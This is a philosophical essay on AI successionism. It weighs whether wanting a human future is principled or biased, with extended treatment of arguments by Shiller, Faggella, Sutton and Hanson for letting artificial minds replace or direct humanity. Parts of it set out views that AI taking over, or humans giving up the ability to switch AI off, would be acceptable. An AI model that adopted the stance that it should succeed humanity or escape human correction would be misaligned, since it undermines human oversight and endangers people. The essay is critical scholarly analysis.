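# Human Loyalty and AI Successors: Is the Wish for a Human Future a Moral Commitment or a Group Bias?

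## The futures in dispute and what it means to call a preference biased

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much human continuity matters. Human continuity means that humans and their descendants survive and carry civilisation forward. Some think this is a goal in its own right. Others accept successionism, the view that it would be good or acceptable for suitable successors to replace humanity. A successor is an artificial mind, or a civilisation of them, that takes humanity's place. Some successionists regard the wish for a human future as a prejudice similar to racism.

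In one possible future, a thousand years from now, ten billion descendants of today's humans live on Earth. In another, ten billion artificial minds live there instead, running on computers. The last humans died of old age centuries earlier, after generations in which fewer and fewer people chose to have children. The artificial minds fall in love, write novels and argue about mathematics, and their lives go exactly as well as the human lives in the first future, with the same happiness and grief. What could justify preferring the human future?

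The case adapts one from the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait of natural ones. Shiller's artificial minds live better lives than humans do, and Shiller concludes that humanity should make way for them. *Eigenism* (2026) instead gives the AIs an advantage in numbers, comparing a human civilisation with a hundred trillion barely contented AIs. Making numbers and welfare equal removes both arguments for the machines, along with the easy reply that they might be miserable or feel nothing. A preference for the human future then needs some other justification.

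### Four futures

People who argue about AI "replacing" humanity often have different outcomes in mind.

In the tool future, AI does much of the work and humans decide what the work is for. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, argued for this future at a symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him describing his alternative, in which "AI is just a tool for us".

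After a handover, humans could be healthy, rich and content, but AI would decide the direction of civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as "in the driver's seat" through most of history, setting its own goals even when it believed they came from a god. The paper warns that an ideology of giving up control could gain ground, and cites Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead.

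Transformation means that humans turn into something else by editing their genes, merging with machines or moving their minds onto computers. The resulting beings would descend from today's people, even if no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*.

Replacement has no such line. Humans are gone, and minds built from scratch have taken their place. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, compares these minds to an invasive species on an island. Replacement could happen by massacre or, as Shiller proposes, by a gradual decline in the human population, without force, in which the last humans have their artificial progeny for company.

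| Future | People alive now | People not yet born | Human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Keep their lives and their say over the future | Are born human and inherit that say | Stays in human hands, though AI changes much of it |
| Handover | Live on, perhaps in comfort, without the final say | Are born human into a world that AI directs | Survives in whatever room AI leaves for it |
| Transformation | Change themselves, or watch their children change | Exist, but grow less and less like today's people | Passes down an unbroken line and changes on the way |
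| Replacement | Die violently, or live out their lives among the last generations | Never exist; artificial minds exist instead | Ends, or becomes an inheritance for artificial minds |

Peaceful replacement is the hardest of these futures to judge because it has no obvious victim. People who never exist have no complaint, but the living may still lose something. The philosopher John Danaher takes up Samuel Scheffler's idea that present lives draw some of their meaning from the expectation that human-like lives will continue after them. Danaher thinks artificial offspring could meet that expectation, so peaceful replacement need not leave the last humans without purpose. That depends largely on whether those humans could see the artificial minds as carrying on what they had started.

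Arguments often shift from one row of the table to another, sometimes because a single word covers both. In a taxonomy of expert views on AI risk, Behrens, Alfour and Miotti group human extinction and permanent human disempowerment under one "extinction doctrine". This grouping is reasonable for forecasting, since on this view either could follow from losing control of a superintelligent AI. But it is a poor guide to how bad the outcomes are, because disempowered humans would still be alive and might be more numerous than ever. The word "extinction" can also make a harmless change sound terrible. A contributor to *Unpicking extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that if humanity gradually changed into something else, *Homo sapiens* would technically be extinct even if nothing bad had happened.

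Accepting transformation also does not commit anyone to accepting replacement. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery accepts very gradual change in which each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, as in the evolution of apes into humans. Panickssery contrasts this with replacement by a species that is not descended from the one it replaces. In the example, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

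Torres argues that the outcomes are linked in practice because transformed humans would have no use for untransformed ones and would soon let them die out. This forecast about how powerful beings would behave may be right, but someone can welcome transformation and still reject the forecast or work to keep it from coming true.

### Who counts, and to whom

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. Smashing a car's windscreen wrongs the owner, not the car. The book chapter *Moral status* attributes the difference to interests, which a car lacks because nothing can go well or badly for it. Many philosophers connect interests with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog with a thorn in its paw feels pain, but a thermostat registers heat without, as far as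 anyone can tell, feeling anything.

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person counts as mattering morally. A vegetarian's circle may include hens that a neighbour's leaves out, but the hens' moral status is the same either way. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people routinely leave AIs outside the circle, though they also express some concern for AI welfare.

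Speciesism is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. If a human and a pig are in equal pain and there is only one dose of painkiller, giving it to the human because they are human is speciesist, but giving it to them because their pain will last longer is not. This definition leaves open whether speciesism is justified. Some authors define speciesism as wrong, which Hopster (2019) advises against in *The Speciesism Debate* because that is the matter in dispute.

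Substratism is giving a mind less moral weight because it runs on a computer rather than a living brain. *Substratism* (2026), a preprint that introduces a scale for measuring the attitude, describes the contrast as silicon and wires against flesh and blood. Someone who discounts an exact computer copy of a human mind for that reason is a substratist, whereas someone who discounts an intelligent flesh-and-blood alien for not being human is a speciesist and may have no view about silicon. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom reject substratism. Their principle, which *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes, is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on.

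Partiality is giving extra weight to people with whom one has a special relationship, such as kin or compatriots. A father shows it when he pays for his daughter's school trip before a stranger's. In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better because they belong to it, as when a manager hires a fellow graduate of the same college over a better candidate. The two look similar from outside, but few people object to the father and most object to the manager. Much of the dispute over human continuity is about whether a person who wants a human future is more like the father or the manager.

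Partiality rests on agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with a phone call. Suppose Ann has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make somebody happy. A call to a stranger that produced as much happiness would then do just as well, and the reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that the person is Ann's own friend, the reason is agent-relative. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, let *p* stand for any person and *A* for any act:

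- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The difference is whether *p* appears in the "if" clause.

### Three reasons for wanting a human future

The simplest reason to prefer a human future is that humans matter more in themselves than their AI successors would. This is a claim about moral status, and moral status gives reasons to every moral agent. If the claim is true, a Martian choosing between the two futures should pick the human one, and so should an artificial mind.

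Kinship is a different reason to prefer a human future. Panickssery grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, and bases the objection to successionism on "a preference toward my own kind". Panickssery would not sterilise or kill family members to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and this implies nothing about how the family ranks against other families. Moral philosophy already distinguishes relationships from moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a parent has both kinds of reason not to kill their own child, but that the relationship does not give the child a higher moral status than the child next door.

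In Nagel's notation, the kinship reason might be written as "if *A* will keep *p*'s own people going, then *p* has reason to promote *A*." Since this formula refers to *p*'s own people and doesn't mention humans, it gives humans a reason to promote a human future and artificial minds with people of their own a reason to promote an artificial one.

A third group wants humans to survive because they think that is the safest way to keep what is valuable. Someone can hold this reason, safekeeping, without caring about species at all. Love, curiosity and humour exist in humans now, and it is uncertain whether a machine that acted as if it had them would feel anything. Safekeeping does not help with the opening choice, because the example stipulates that the artificial lives go well, but nobody can stipulate that outside a thought experiment. Shiller calls doubt about whether anyone could know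 that a machine has a mind "very reasonable", but warns opponents of replacement not to rely on it, since a better understanding of minds might remove it.

Even people who think very highly of humanity can hold some of these reasons without the others. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and want to prevent their extinction. But they base that value on sentience, consciousness and rationality, which a machine might also have, so they recommend building artificial heirs to carry it on if extinction threatens. Panickssery would also try to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but would not choose one over human descendants just because it was better.

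### When a preference is a bias

In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly (2022) defines bias, when the word is used as a criticism, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Referees ought to be impartial between teams, so a referee who keeps favouring one of them is biased. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this definition is too broad. A referee who misunderstands a basketball rule, and misapplies it to both teams equally often, departs from the rules systematically but is incompetent rather than biased. The reviewer holds that being unbiased requires treating relevantly similar cases in similar ways, which the incompetent referee does.

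Calling a preference biased presupposes a norm that it breaks. A mother who cheers only for her daughter's team breaks no norm, because spectators have no duty to be impartial. To call the preference for a human future biased is, in effect, to claim that choosing between civilisations requires impartiality, as refereeing does. People who defend loyalty deny this. Kelly argues that morality sometimes requires bias, and that people's judgments about who is biased depend partly on their own views of the topic. Each side can therefore sincerely find the other biased without having shown that it is, so it helps to have tests that don't assume the answer.

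The relevance test is whether the preference tracks a morally relevant feature. Drawing a line is not wrong in itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on fear of AI as an alien "other", observes that ethics always involves drawing lines, and that we need to explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave. A claim that humans have superior worth passes the test if it rests on some capacity that humans have and the artificial minds lack. But such a claim cannot favour humans in the opening choice, where the artificial minds lack no such capacity. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that AIs which differ from humans in no morally relevant respect are possible, and that such AIs would deserve similar moral consideration. The preference is most open to the charge of bias when a defender still ranks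 humans higher than these AIs, because the defender can cite only species or substrate and must explain why facts such as whom one can mate with should bear on moral status.

Kinship is a different case, because relationships can matter morally even when the beings themselves are alike. But extending this point from family to species is doubtful, since people a thousand years from now will be strangers to everyone alive today. Panickssery's family comparison depends on the unproven assumption that common descent is enough of a relationship to justify partiality.

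Another test, the reflection test, is whether the holder would keep the preference after learning the facts and hearing the objections. Panickssery describes the attachment to one's own kind as hardwired by biology. A commenter replied that their urge to hurt opponents is hardwired too, and that they work hard to sideline it. A person can have a drive without endorsing it. Similarly, Hopster notes that surveys tend to capture people's first reactions rather than the views they would hold after discussion. Kinship probably passes the test for many people, since parents who learn why evolution favoured parental love go on loving their children. Bare substratism may not, at least for someone who realises that they were worried about machines feeling nothing, not about silicon. The test's weakness is that a thoughtful bigot can pass it. Under debunking arguments, in which a belief is unjustified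 because of what caused it, a bad origin would count against even an endorsed preference.

The swap test is whether a preference survives exchanging the groups. One of the two ways to exchange them is to trade places and consider whether the other group may favor its own members in the same way. Panickssery passes this version easily, finding it odd to think that other people should prefer Panickssery's family to their own. Someone who defends human loyalty to humans but condemns artificial minds for equal loyalty to their own kind fails it, unless the claim was really that humans have superior worth.

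The other way is to keep the principle and change the group in it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has entertained the principle that it matters morally whether an interest belongs to a human. Hopster asks why a racist could not say the same about the interests of white men. Kagan answers that racism and sexism rest on false empirical claims, while giving humans priority rests on a moral intuition that people may legitimately rely on. Hopster is not persuaded, because some intuitions are more reliable than others. A nationalist who grants every nation the same right to favour its own can trade places without difficulty, so a defender of human loyalty also needs to explain what makes species a better basis for loyalty than race.

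A preference that fails a swap needs a defence, but it may still be justified. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a similar device against status quo bias. Anyone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the present lifespan happens to be about right. A forum entry titled *Reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord's caution that people can often meet this challenge. Someone who wants a human future for safekeeping can meet it with evidence about which minds are likely to protect what matters. But if they would trust unknown human rulers a thousand years from now without evidence, and no amount of evidence would lead them to trust a machine, their preference is hard to distinguish from favouritism.

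## The case that a better mind should take humanity's place

Successionists think people should set aside the preference for a human future, or at least not let it decide whether artificial minds should replace humanity. Some say only that artificial minds will take over and that humans should accept it. Others say it would be right to help them do so.

### From mind children to the biological bootloader

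In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would outgrow and displace their makers. Humans pass on both genes and culture. Moravec reasoned that machines could take over the culture, and that they would no longer need the genes once they could maintain and improve themselves. He thought of these machines as humanity's children and was cheerful about the prospect. The book also imagines a robot surgeon gradually moving a living person's mind into a computer, so individuals might become machines themselves even as machines replace the species.

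Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025, has argued in talks and interviews that succession to AI is inevitable. He reasons that nobody speaks for all of humanity and could stop it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain the most power over time. These are predictions, and they could be correct even if the outcome were dreadful, just as a doctor can correctly predict an epidemic.

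One of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession is a comparison with parenthood, which the economist Robin Hanson has developed at greater length. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. A separate reason is that what matters about humans could outlast their bodies. Sutton told the magazine Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". David A. Price, who wrote the Wall Street Journal essay, calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". The title of Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* goes too far, at least for Sutton, who speaks openly and whose quoted remarks express acceptance more than hope.

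Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view, though most of the evidence comes from Elon Musk, who fell out with him over it. In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the company's entire origin to Page calling him a "specieist". According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk told the court he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

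Musk told the story differently in a podcast interview released on 1 December 2026, which the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In this version, Musk said at his birthday party in Napa that the future must contain humans and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Page accepts a massacre in the courtroom version, but here he objects only to favouring humans, which someone who opposed all killing could also do. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, gave a milder account in *Life 3.0* (2017), where Page describes digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* nevertheless names Page as one of Silicon Valley's "pro-extinctionist" technologists, whom it distinguishes from the pessimists and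 radical environmentalists who want no creatures like us to exist at all.

Musk's own position has changed. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted the hope that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something greater. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported that by October 2026 he thought humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worried about safety.

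Two months later, in the podcast, Musk said that machine intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He still wanted humans to remain as a safety net, because they have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. This safekeeping reason would weaken if the machines proved reliable. The future Musk said he liked best comes from Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superhuman AIs look after contented humans. That future is closer to a handover than to human control, so Musk may not want humans to stay in charge, even though he puts himself on the human team.

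### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcast host, has tried to set a standard for which machines would deserve to inherit the world, a question that Sutton's forecast and Page's reported remarks largely leave open. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, govern and determine the future path of life. An AI that seized power would not meet this definition if it lacked moral value, however capable it was.

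Faggella requires two traits of a successor. The first is consciousness, because in a universe of machines that felt nothing, things could not go well for anyone. The second is autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system's ability to produce and maintain itself. He uses it more broadly, for a mind's ability to keep developing and open up new kinds of experience and value. A conscious machine that repeated the same pleasant experience forever would lack this second trait.

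The second trait rests on Faggella's notion of potentia, a word he takes from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He uses it for all the powers living things use to persist and act, from a shell or an eye to language and science, along with powers no human can conceive of. Over billions of years, life has gone from single cells to creatures that do mathematics, and Faggella sees no reason why this expansion should stop with humans. He compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a while. *Brian Thomas Swimme*, an episode of his podcast series, features a cosmologist who starts from the similar claim that humanity is not the centre of value.

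Faggella hopes that a successor would treat humans well, but he does not make their permanent survival or control a condition of a good future. He expects the human form to disappear eventually, with or without AI. He does not want to rush, because a race between companies or countries could produce an unworthy machine with great power and no inner life. He therefore favours international coordination to slow the race, which some people who reject his goal also support.

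Faggella has also gathered people to discuss the idea. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) summarises Wired's account of a symposium for about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The symposium's premise was that advanced AI might become so superior, morally and intellectually, that it should guide the future of life on Earth. At a later invitation-only symposium, in September 2025, Brad Carson made his plea for AI as a tool. This was a dissenting view there, though Sigal Samuel, who reported on the event for Vox, observed that it would be "a normal thing to say in most circles". Samuel's article calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists.

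People now use the word "successor" loosely in these discussions. In another episode of the series, *Joe Carlsmith*, the guest's candidate for successor is a wiser civilisation powered by AI. Humans might well belong to it, and someone could welcome it without wanting any human family line to end.

### Shiller's argument step by step

Derek Shiller's argument for replacement does without cosmic evolution and potentia. It also does not depend on why people find successionism attractive, which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes to the relief it offers from painful thoughts about AI. It can be put in five premises:

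1. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives go much better than human lives.
3. Resources are limited, and the resources that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
4. Being human, or being made of living tissue, has no value in itself that would justify keeping humanity going at the expense of better lives.
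5. Humanity could die out gradually, without great cost to the people alive at the time.

Therefore, once such beings are possible, we have a strong moral reason to let humanity die out and devote its resources to them.

Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, accept the first premise and would drop its limit on sacrifice. Average utilitarians, who want the highest average well-being, also accept the premise. People with no general theory may accept it too if they agree with the philosopher Julian Savulescu that prospective parents should choose the child expected to have the best life. People with person-affecting views oppose it because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On their view, if nobody builds the artificial utopia, its inhabitants never exist and so can't miss out on anything.

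Shiller answers with the example of global warming. Suppose we keep polluting for our own gain, and this also changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people who suffer in the hotter world would not have existed otherwise, so if their lives are worth living, the pollution has not made them worse off. Most of us still think the pollution is wrong. Shiller argues that it must be wrong because we chose a future with lower well-being over one with higher well-being, and that a reason not to choose the worse future is equally a reason to choose the better one. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects does some harm, so almost none could be justified if harms counted and benefits did not.

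This seriously challenges person-affecting views, but their defenders can answer that every future person has a claim to a decent life, free of famine and avoidable disease, and that we wrong people by creating conditions in which they cannot have one. On this view, pollution wrongs future people, but having ordinary human children does not, provided their lives are decent, even if something more wonderful could have existed in their place. The view can still let benefits outweigh small harms when governments choose policies. Its weakness is that it has to draw a line between a decent life and a merely tolerable one, and total utilitarians will ask why improvements above that line should count for so little.

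The second premise depends partly on what makes a life go well. Hedonists, who think a good life consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, should find the premise easy to accept, since designers could leave out chronic pain and the decline of old age. Those who also value achievement might worry that a life without obstacles would be shallow. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but replies that designers could include whichever ones do, even death or a hopeless search for love. Evolution selected for survival, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had given humans exactly the best amount of misery. Aristotelians can make a deeper objection, because they think flourishing means living well as the kind of creature one is. On that view, it may make no more sense to ask whether a flourishing machine is doing better than a flourishing human than to ask whether an oak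 is doing better than a horse.

Some people would prefer to improve humans, by curing ageing and perhaps cruelty. Shiller doubts that this would be as easy as starting afresh, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and most traits come from complex interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space. Here the argument relies on its third premise. Humans farm a large share of the Earth's surface, and the same resources might support many more good lives if they went to artificial minds that needed no organic material.

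The strength of this argument depends on how many resources humans use. Suppose a unit of resources yields one unit of well-being when spent on humans and ten when spent on artificial minds, and that there are 100 units of resources. An all-human world then contains 100 units of well-being and an all-artificial world 1,000. A world that keeps 1 per cent of its resources for humans contains 991, so making room for artificial minds achieves nearly all the gain without removing the last humans. If the machines spread through space, as Musk imagines, the human share of resources could be far smaller.

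A strict maximiser would still want the last nine units. But the first premise is about great improvements that require comparatively little sacrifice, and nine units in a thousand may not qualify when gaining them requires the end of a species. Shiller seems to see this, and answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by allowing that "a token number of human beings" might live on in small communities. So the resource argument alone supports a world with far fewer humans more strongly than a world with none.

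Utilitarians accept the fourth premise, since they count well-being wherever it occurs. Many Kantians would agree that species does not matter in itself, because they base moral status on rational agency, but they would resist treating persons as containers for well-being that can be replaced with better ones. Those who think that being human gives extra moral status reject the premise. Shiller considers naturalness as a trait machines could not copy, but calls it ad hoc to choose naturalness as a chief virtue. That seems fair, since harmful things such as smallpox are also natural.

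Kinship is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on humans having a higher moral status. Shiller calls attachment to our own species understandable, but says that such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of one's own sex, race or species, and that a fair reader should set them aside. This argument assumes the impartiality that defenders of kinship reject.

The argument also implies a stronger thesis, which Shiller mentions only in a footnote and considers about as plausible: we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and replace it with artificial creatures, since wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives. The argument therefore does not single humans out. The stronger thesis is also hard to reconcile with the reply about diversity, which suggests returning much of the Earth to its natural state. Readers who object to replacing every bird and whale may suspect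 that their reasons for rejecting the first or fourth premise have nothing to do with loyalty to humans. Shiller acknowledges that one could read the whole argument as a reductio, in which case anyone who finds the conclusion absurd should look for a false assumption.

### What makes a mind better

For Shiller, a successor is better if its life goes better for it. Other successionists use different measures. Price reports that Sutton asked why an AI that became smarter than people, and so could become more powerful than them, shouldn't do so. But among humans, we don't think intelligence gives anyone a stronger claim to live or to own the Earth. If it did, the smartest million people could ask everyone else to make way for them. Survival and complexity are no better as measures. Survival would rank a hardy bacterium above a gentle species that died out in an ice age, and complexity would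 give a hurricane some moral standing.

A successionist can reply that traits such as intelligence are signs of worth, or means to it, rather than worth itself. An intelligent mind can understand and enjoy things that a simpler one cannot, as humans can enjoy music that means nothing to a snail. This is plausible, and it implies that intelligence matters because of the experiences it makes possible, so a brilliant machine without experiences would not be better than a contented snail.

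Faggella's account largely avoids this problem because it requires consciousness. But potentia includes the power to dominate and deceive, which helps creatures persist, so a conscious tyrant that kept finding new ways to suffer and inflict suffering might have both of the traits he requires. He could answer that such a being would not be morally valuable, as his definition demands. Moral value would then have to be judged separately, yet he also holds that most value lies beyond what humans can conceive. The less humans can understand a successor's goods, the less they can check that those goods are good. To "gladly prefer" the successor would then mean trusting its own word. Faggella can fairly reply that an ape could not have foreseen poetry either, but the ape did not have to choose poets over its own descendants on the basis of a promise.

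### Whether anyone would be there

Shiller's argument fails if the successors feel nothing, because then their lives would not go better than ours. Shiller argues briefly that they could feel. Neurons appear to control everything we do. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, engineers could build a being that acts as we do. And we already believe that other animals have experiences like ours when similar processes make them behave in similar ways.

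The inference is reasonable for a machine that copies the brain's organisation, but much weaker for one that learned to behave like a human from human writing, because such a machine would talk about joy and grief whether or not it felt them. There is currently no agreed test for whether it does. Musk made a similar point about conversational skill in the podcast, saying it is no surprise that these systems talk better than most people, since they learn from an enormous stock of human conversation.

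Wrongly replacing humanity would also be harder to correct than wrongly keeping it. If humans stayed and later learned that the machines were conscious, they could share more of the world with them, but if humans died out and the machines were not conscious, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. The successionist's best answer is that this is a reason to wait. Shiller's conclusion applies only once the right kind of being exists, and a gradual replacement over several centuries would leave time to study consciousness and change course. But waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and it may not. If the doubt never goes away, the decision depends on how one weighs the chance of a great gain against the chance of a universe without consciousness.

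### Killing, childlessness and consent

Page's reported answer to Musk would lead to a world without humans, and so would Shiller's proposal, but they would do very different things to people. When Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton's answer began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Killing wrongs people because of what they lose, even if their DNA isn't sacred. An alien with no DNA would lose just as much if it were killed.

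Most moral theories forbid killing a person to make room for a happier one. A doctor, for example, may not let a gloomy patient die to free the bed for a cheerful one. This is hard to explain under the simplest form of total utilitarianism, in which a killing is an improvement whenever the replacement life is better by enough to outweigh the pain and fear. Many utilitarians respond by adding rules against killing, because they think people who follow such rules do better overall.

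Shiller rules out force and suicide, and says nobody should be barred from having children. It is less clear what in the argument excludes force. The first premise covers only comparatively small sacrifices, but Shiller also thinks the reason for replacement grows with every generation that would enjoy the utopia. The misery of one forcibly sterilised generation would be comparatively small next to a million good years. Something other than the size of the sacrifice therefore has to rule out force, and Shiller mentions a possible right to reproductive autonomy. A successionist can consistently accept that right, but doing so concedes that something can outweigh more and better lives, and opponents may ask whether other considerations could too.

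If everyone is free to refuse, extinction is also unlikely. Suppose 99 per cent of eight billion people decide to have no children. The remaining 80 million, growing by 1 per cent a year, would number eight billion again in less than 500 years. Voluntary replacement needs nearly everyone to agree, and nearly all the dissenters' descendants to agree later. Otherwise, either humans and artificial minds live side by side or someone pressures the people who refuse. The case for creating artificial minds doesn't require humans to disappear anyway. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making them could add meaning to our own lives, and we would have to be alive to benefit from that.

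Consent matters most when replacement comes as a by-product of building powerful AI, because a few companies could expose everyone alive to a risk of death without asking them. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that Sutton and Page wanted to play dice with humanity's future and that this should be a crime. Successionists can reply that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution either, and that no generation asks the next for permission to shape its world. This is a decent reply about unborn people, who cannot be asked, but it doesn't justify risking the lives of people alive today without their consent.

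Even a peaceful decline could be less voluntary than it looks. People might have fewer children because they had read Shiller and agreed, or because AI companions were easier than spouses and the machines' owners had bid up the price of land. Birth statistics would look the same in both cases, but humanity would have chosen to step aside only in the first. A successionist who relies on consent therefore has reason to care how much power the machines already have while humans are deciding.

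## The case that fear of AI descendants is fear of strangers

The economist Robin Hanson points out that our own distant descendants will also be strange, powerful and beyond our control, and asks why people who take that calmly are so afraid of AI. He answers that they are "othering" the AIs, treating them as a hostile out-group because they are different. His claim is weaker than the successionists', since he does not argue that artificial minds would be better than humans. He made most of his case in essays and recorded conversations in 2023, and returned to it in a post called "Don't Other AIs" on 25 September 2026.

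### From drifting values to partiality

Hanson starts with how much human values have already changed. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in which Hanson lists what would trouble ancient people about the present. We have stopped worshipping their gods and honouring family lineages, we talk back to authority, and we put romance before family duty. Hanson thinks values changed because living conditions did, and that arguments had little to do with it. In his account, farming societies prized hierarchy and obedience, and as people grew richer they drifted back towards the looser habits of foragers, at least outside work.

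He expects the same to happen again, with or without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, from April 2023, he assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, a thousand years of change would take twenty years. Many people would then live to meet descendants more powerful than themselves who did not share their values.

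Rapid change is hard to assume without AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and halt innovation, possibly for centuries, unless human-level AI or computer emulations of human brains arrive first. The slower version of his future doesn't need digital minds, because values can change a great deal in a thousand years without any speed-up.

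Hanson argues in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that companies will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs have to fit into jobs and relationships that humans shaped. Adults similarly press children to act as if they shared adult values, and eventually the children mostly do. Hanson expects AI values to drift along with human ones while AIs make up a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it.

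AIs that shared much of our culture could still rob or kill us, as humans sometimes do to each other. But Hanson doubts that kindness is the main thing stopping humans from doing this more often. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their property. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because a successful grab would make the next one easier, and they might be its victims. He expects the same pressures to restrain AIs, which many competing organisations will supply and monitor.

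If all this is right, AIs are not much more threatening than future humans, and the extra fear needs another explanation. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written in May 2023 after more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, Hanson proposes partiality. He noticed that people who were very worried about AI also tended to believe in a lasting human essence, attribute peace to goodwill, expect AIs to be selfish and good at conspiring, and place little value on AI experiences. Hanson compares them with people who favour their own race or nation and think poorly of everyone else's motives. He suspects that evolution gave us a useful loyalty to particular factions, and that our minds wrongly apply it against any group that seems different enough.

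The pattern Hanson describes may well be real, but causes other than partiality could produce it. An engineer who believes that training gives developers little control over what an AI ends up wanting will expect AIs to be alien and possibly deceptive, and will worry about them even without any loyalty to humans as a group. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can lead to othering, as well as the reverse, but his conversations can't establish which came first in any particular person.

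### A demand for consistency

Hanson argues that we should let digital minds change their values in roughly the same ways, and to roughly the same degree, as biological humans would have without them. He would apply this standard even if digital minds changed faster and so went through the same amount of cultural change sooner. His argument doesn't depend on the belief that AIs could become our moral superiors, which successionists hold according to the Vox definition that Torres quotes.

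Someone could be consistent by fearing future humans more instead of fearing AIs less. Hanson resists this because he also wants civilisation to grow and spread through space, and he thinks people who could see the future clearly would vote to stop it. A reader can share his view of consistency without sharing his desire for growth.

At one point Hanson does lean towards the machines, writing that if digital minds turned out to fix problems in how human cultures now evolve, that would be a reason to prefer them. The subtitle of The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, an episode in Faggella's podcast series on worthy successors, gives his criterion that a successor must be adaptive. This is a preference for whatever can last, and it does not depend on Shiller's claim that artificial lives would go better.

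### Humans in a thousand years and AIs in a hundred

Hanson's yardstick allows a direct comparison between a human society a thousand years from now and an AI society a hundred years from now. According to Lantz's paraphrase, he puts the present doubling time of the economy at about 15 years. A thousand years at that rate contains about 67 doublings. An AI economy that doubled every 18 months would get through the same number in a century:

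1000 ÷ 15 ≈ 67 ≈ 100 ÷ 1.5

No real economy could grow for that long, since 67 doublings would multiply its output by about 10²⁰. But if cultural change keeps pace with growth, as Hanson assumes, the two societies would be equally different from ours. He thinks an AI economy might double every few months. At three months per doubling, its culture would change that much in about 17 years.

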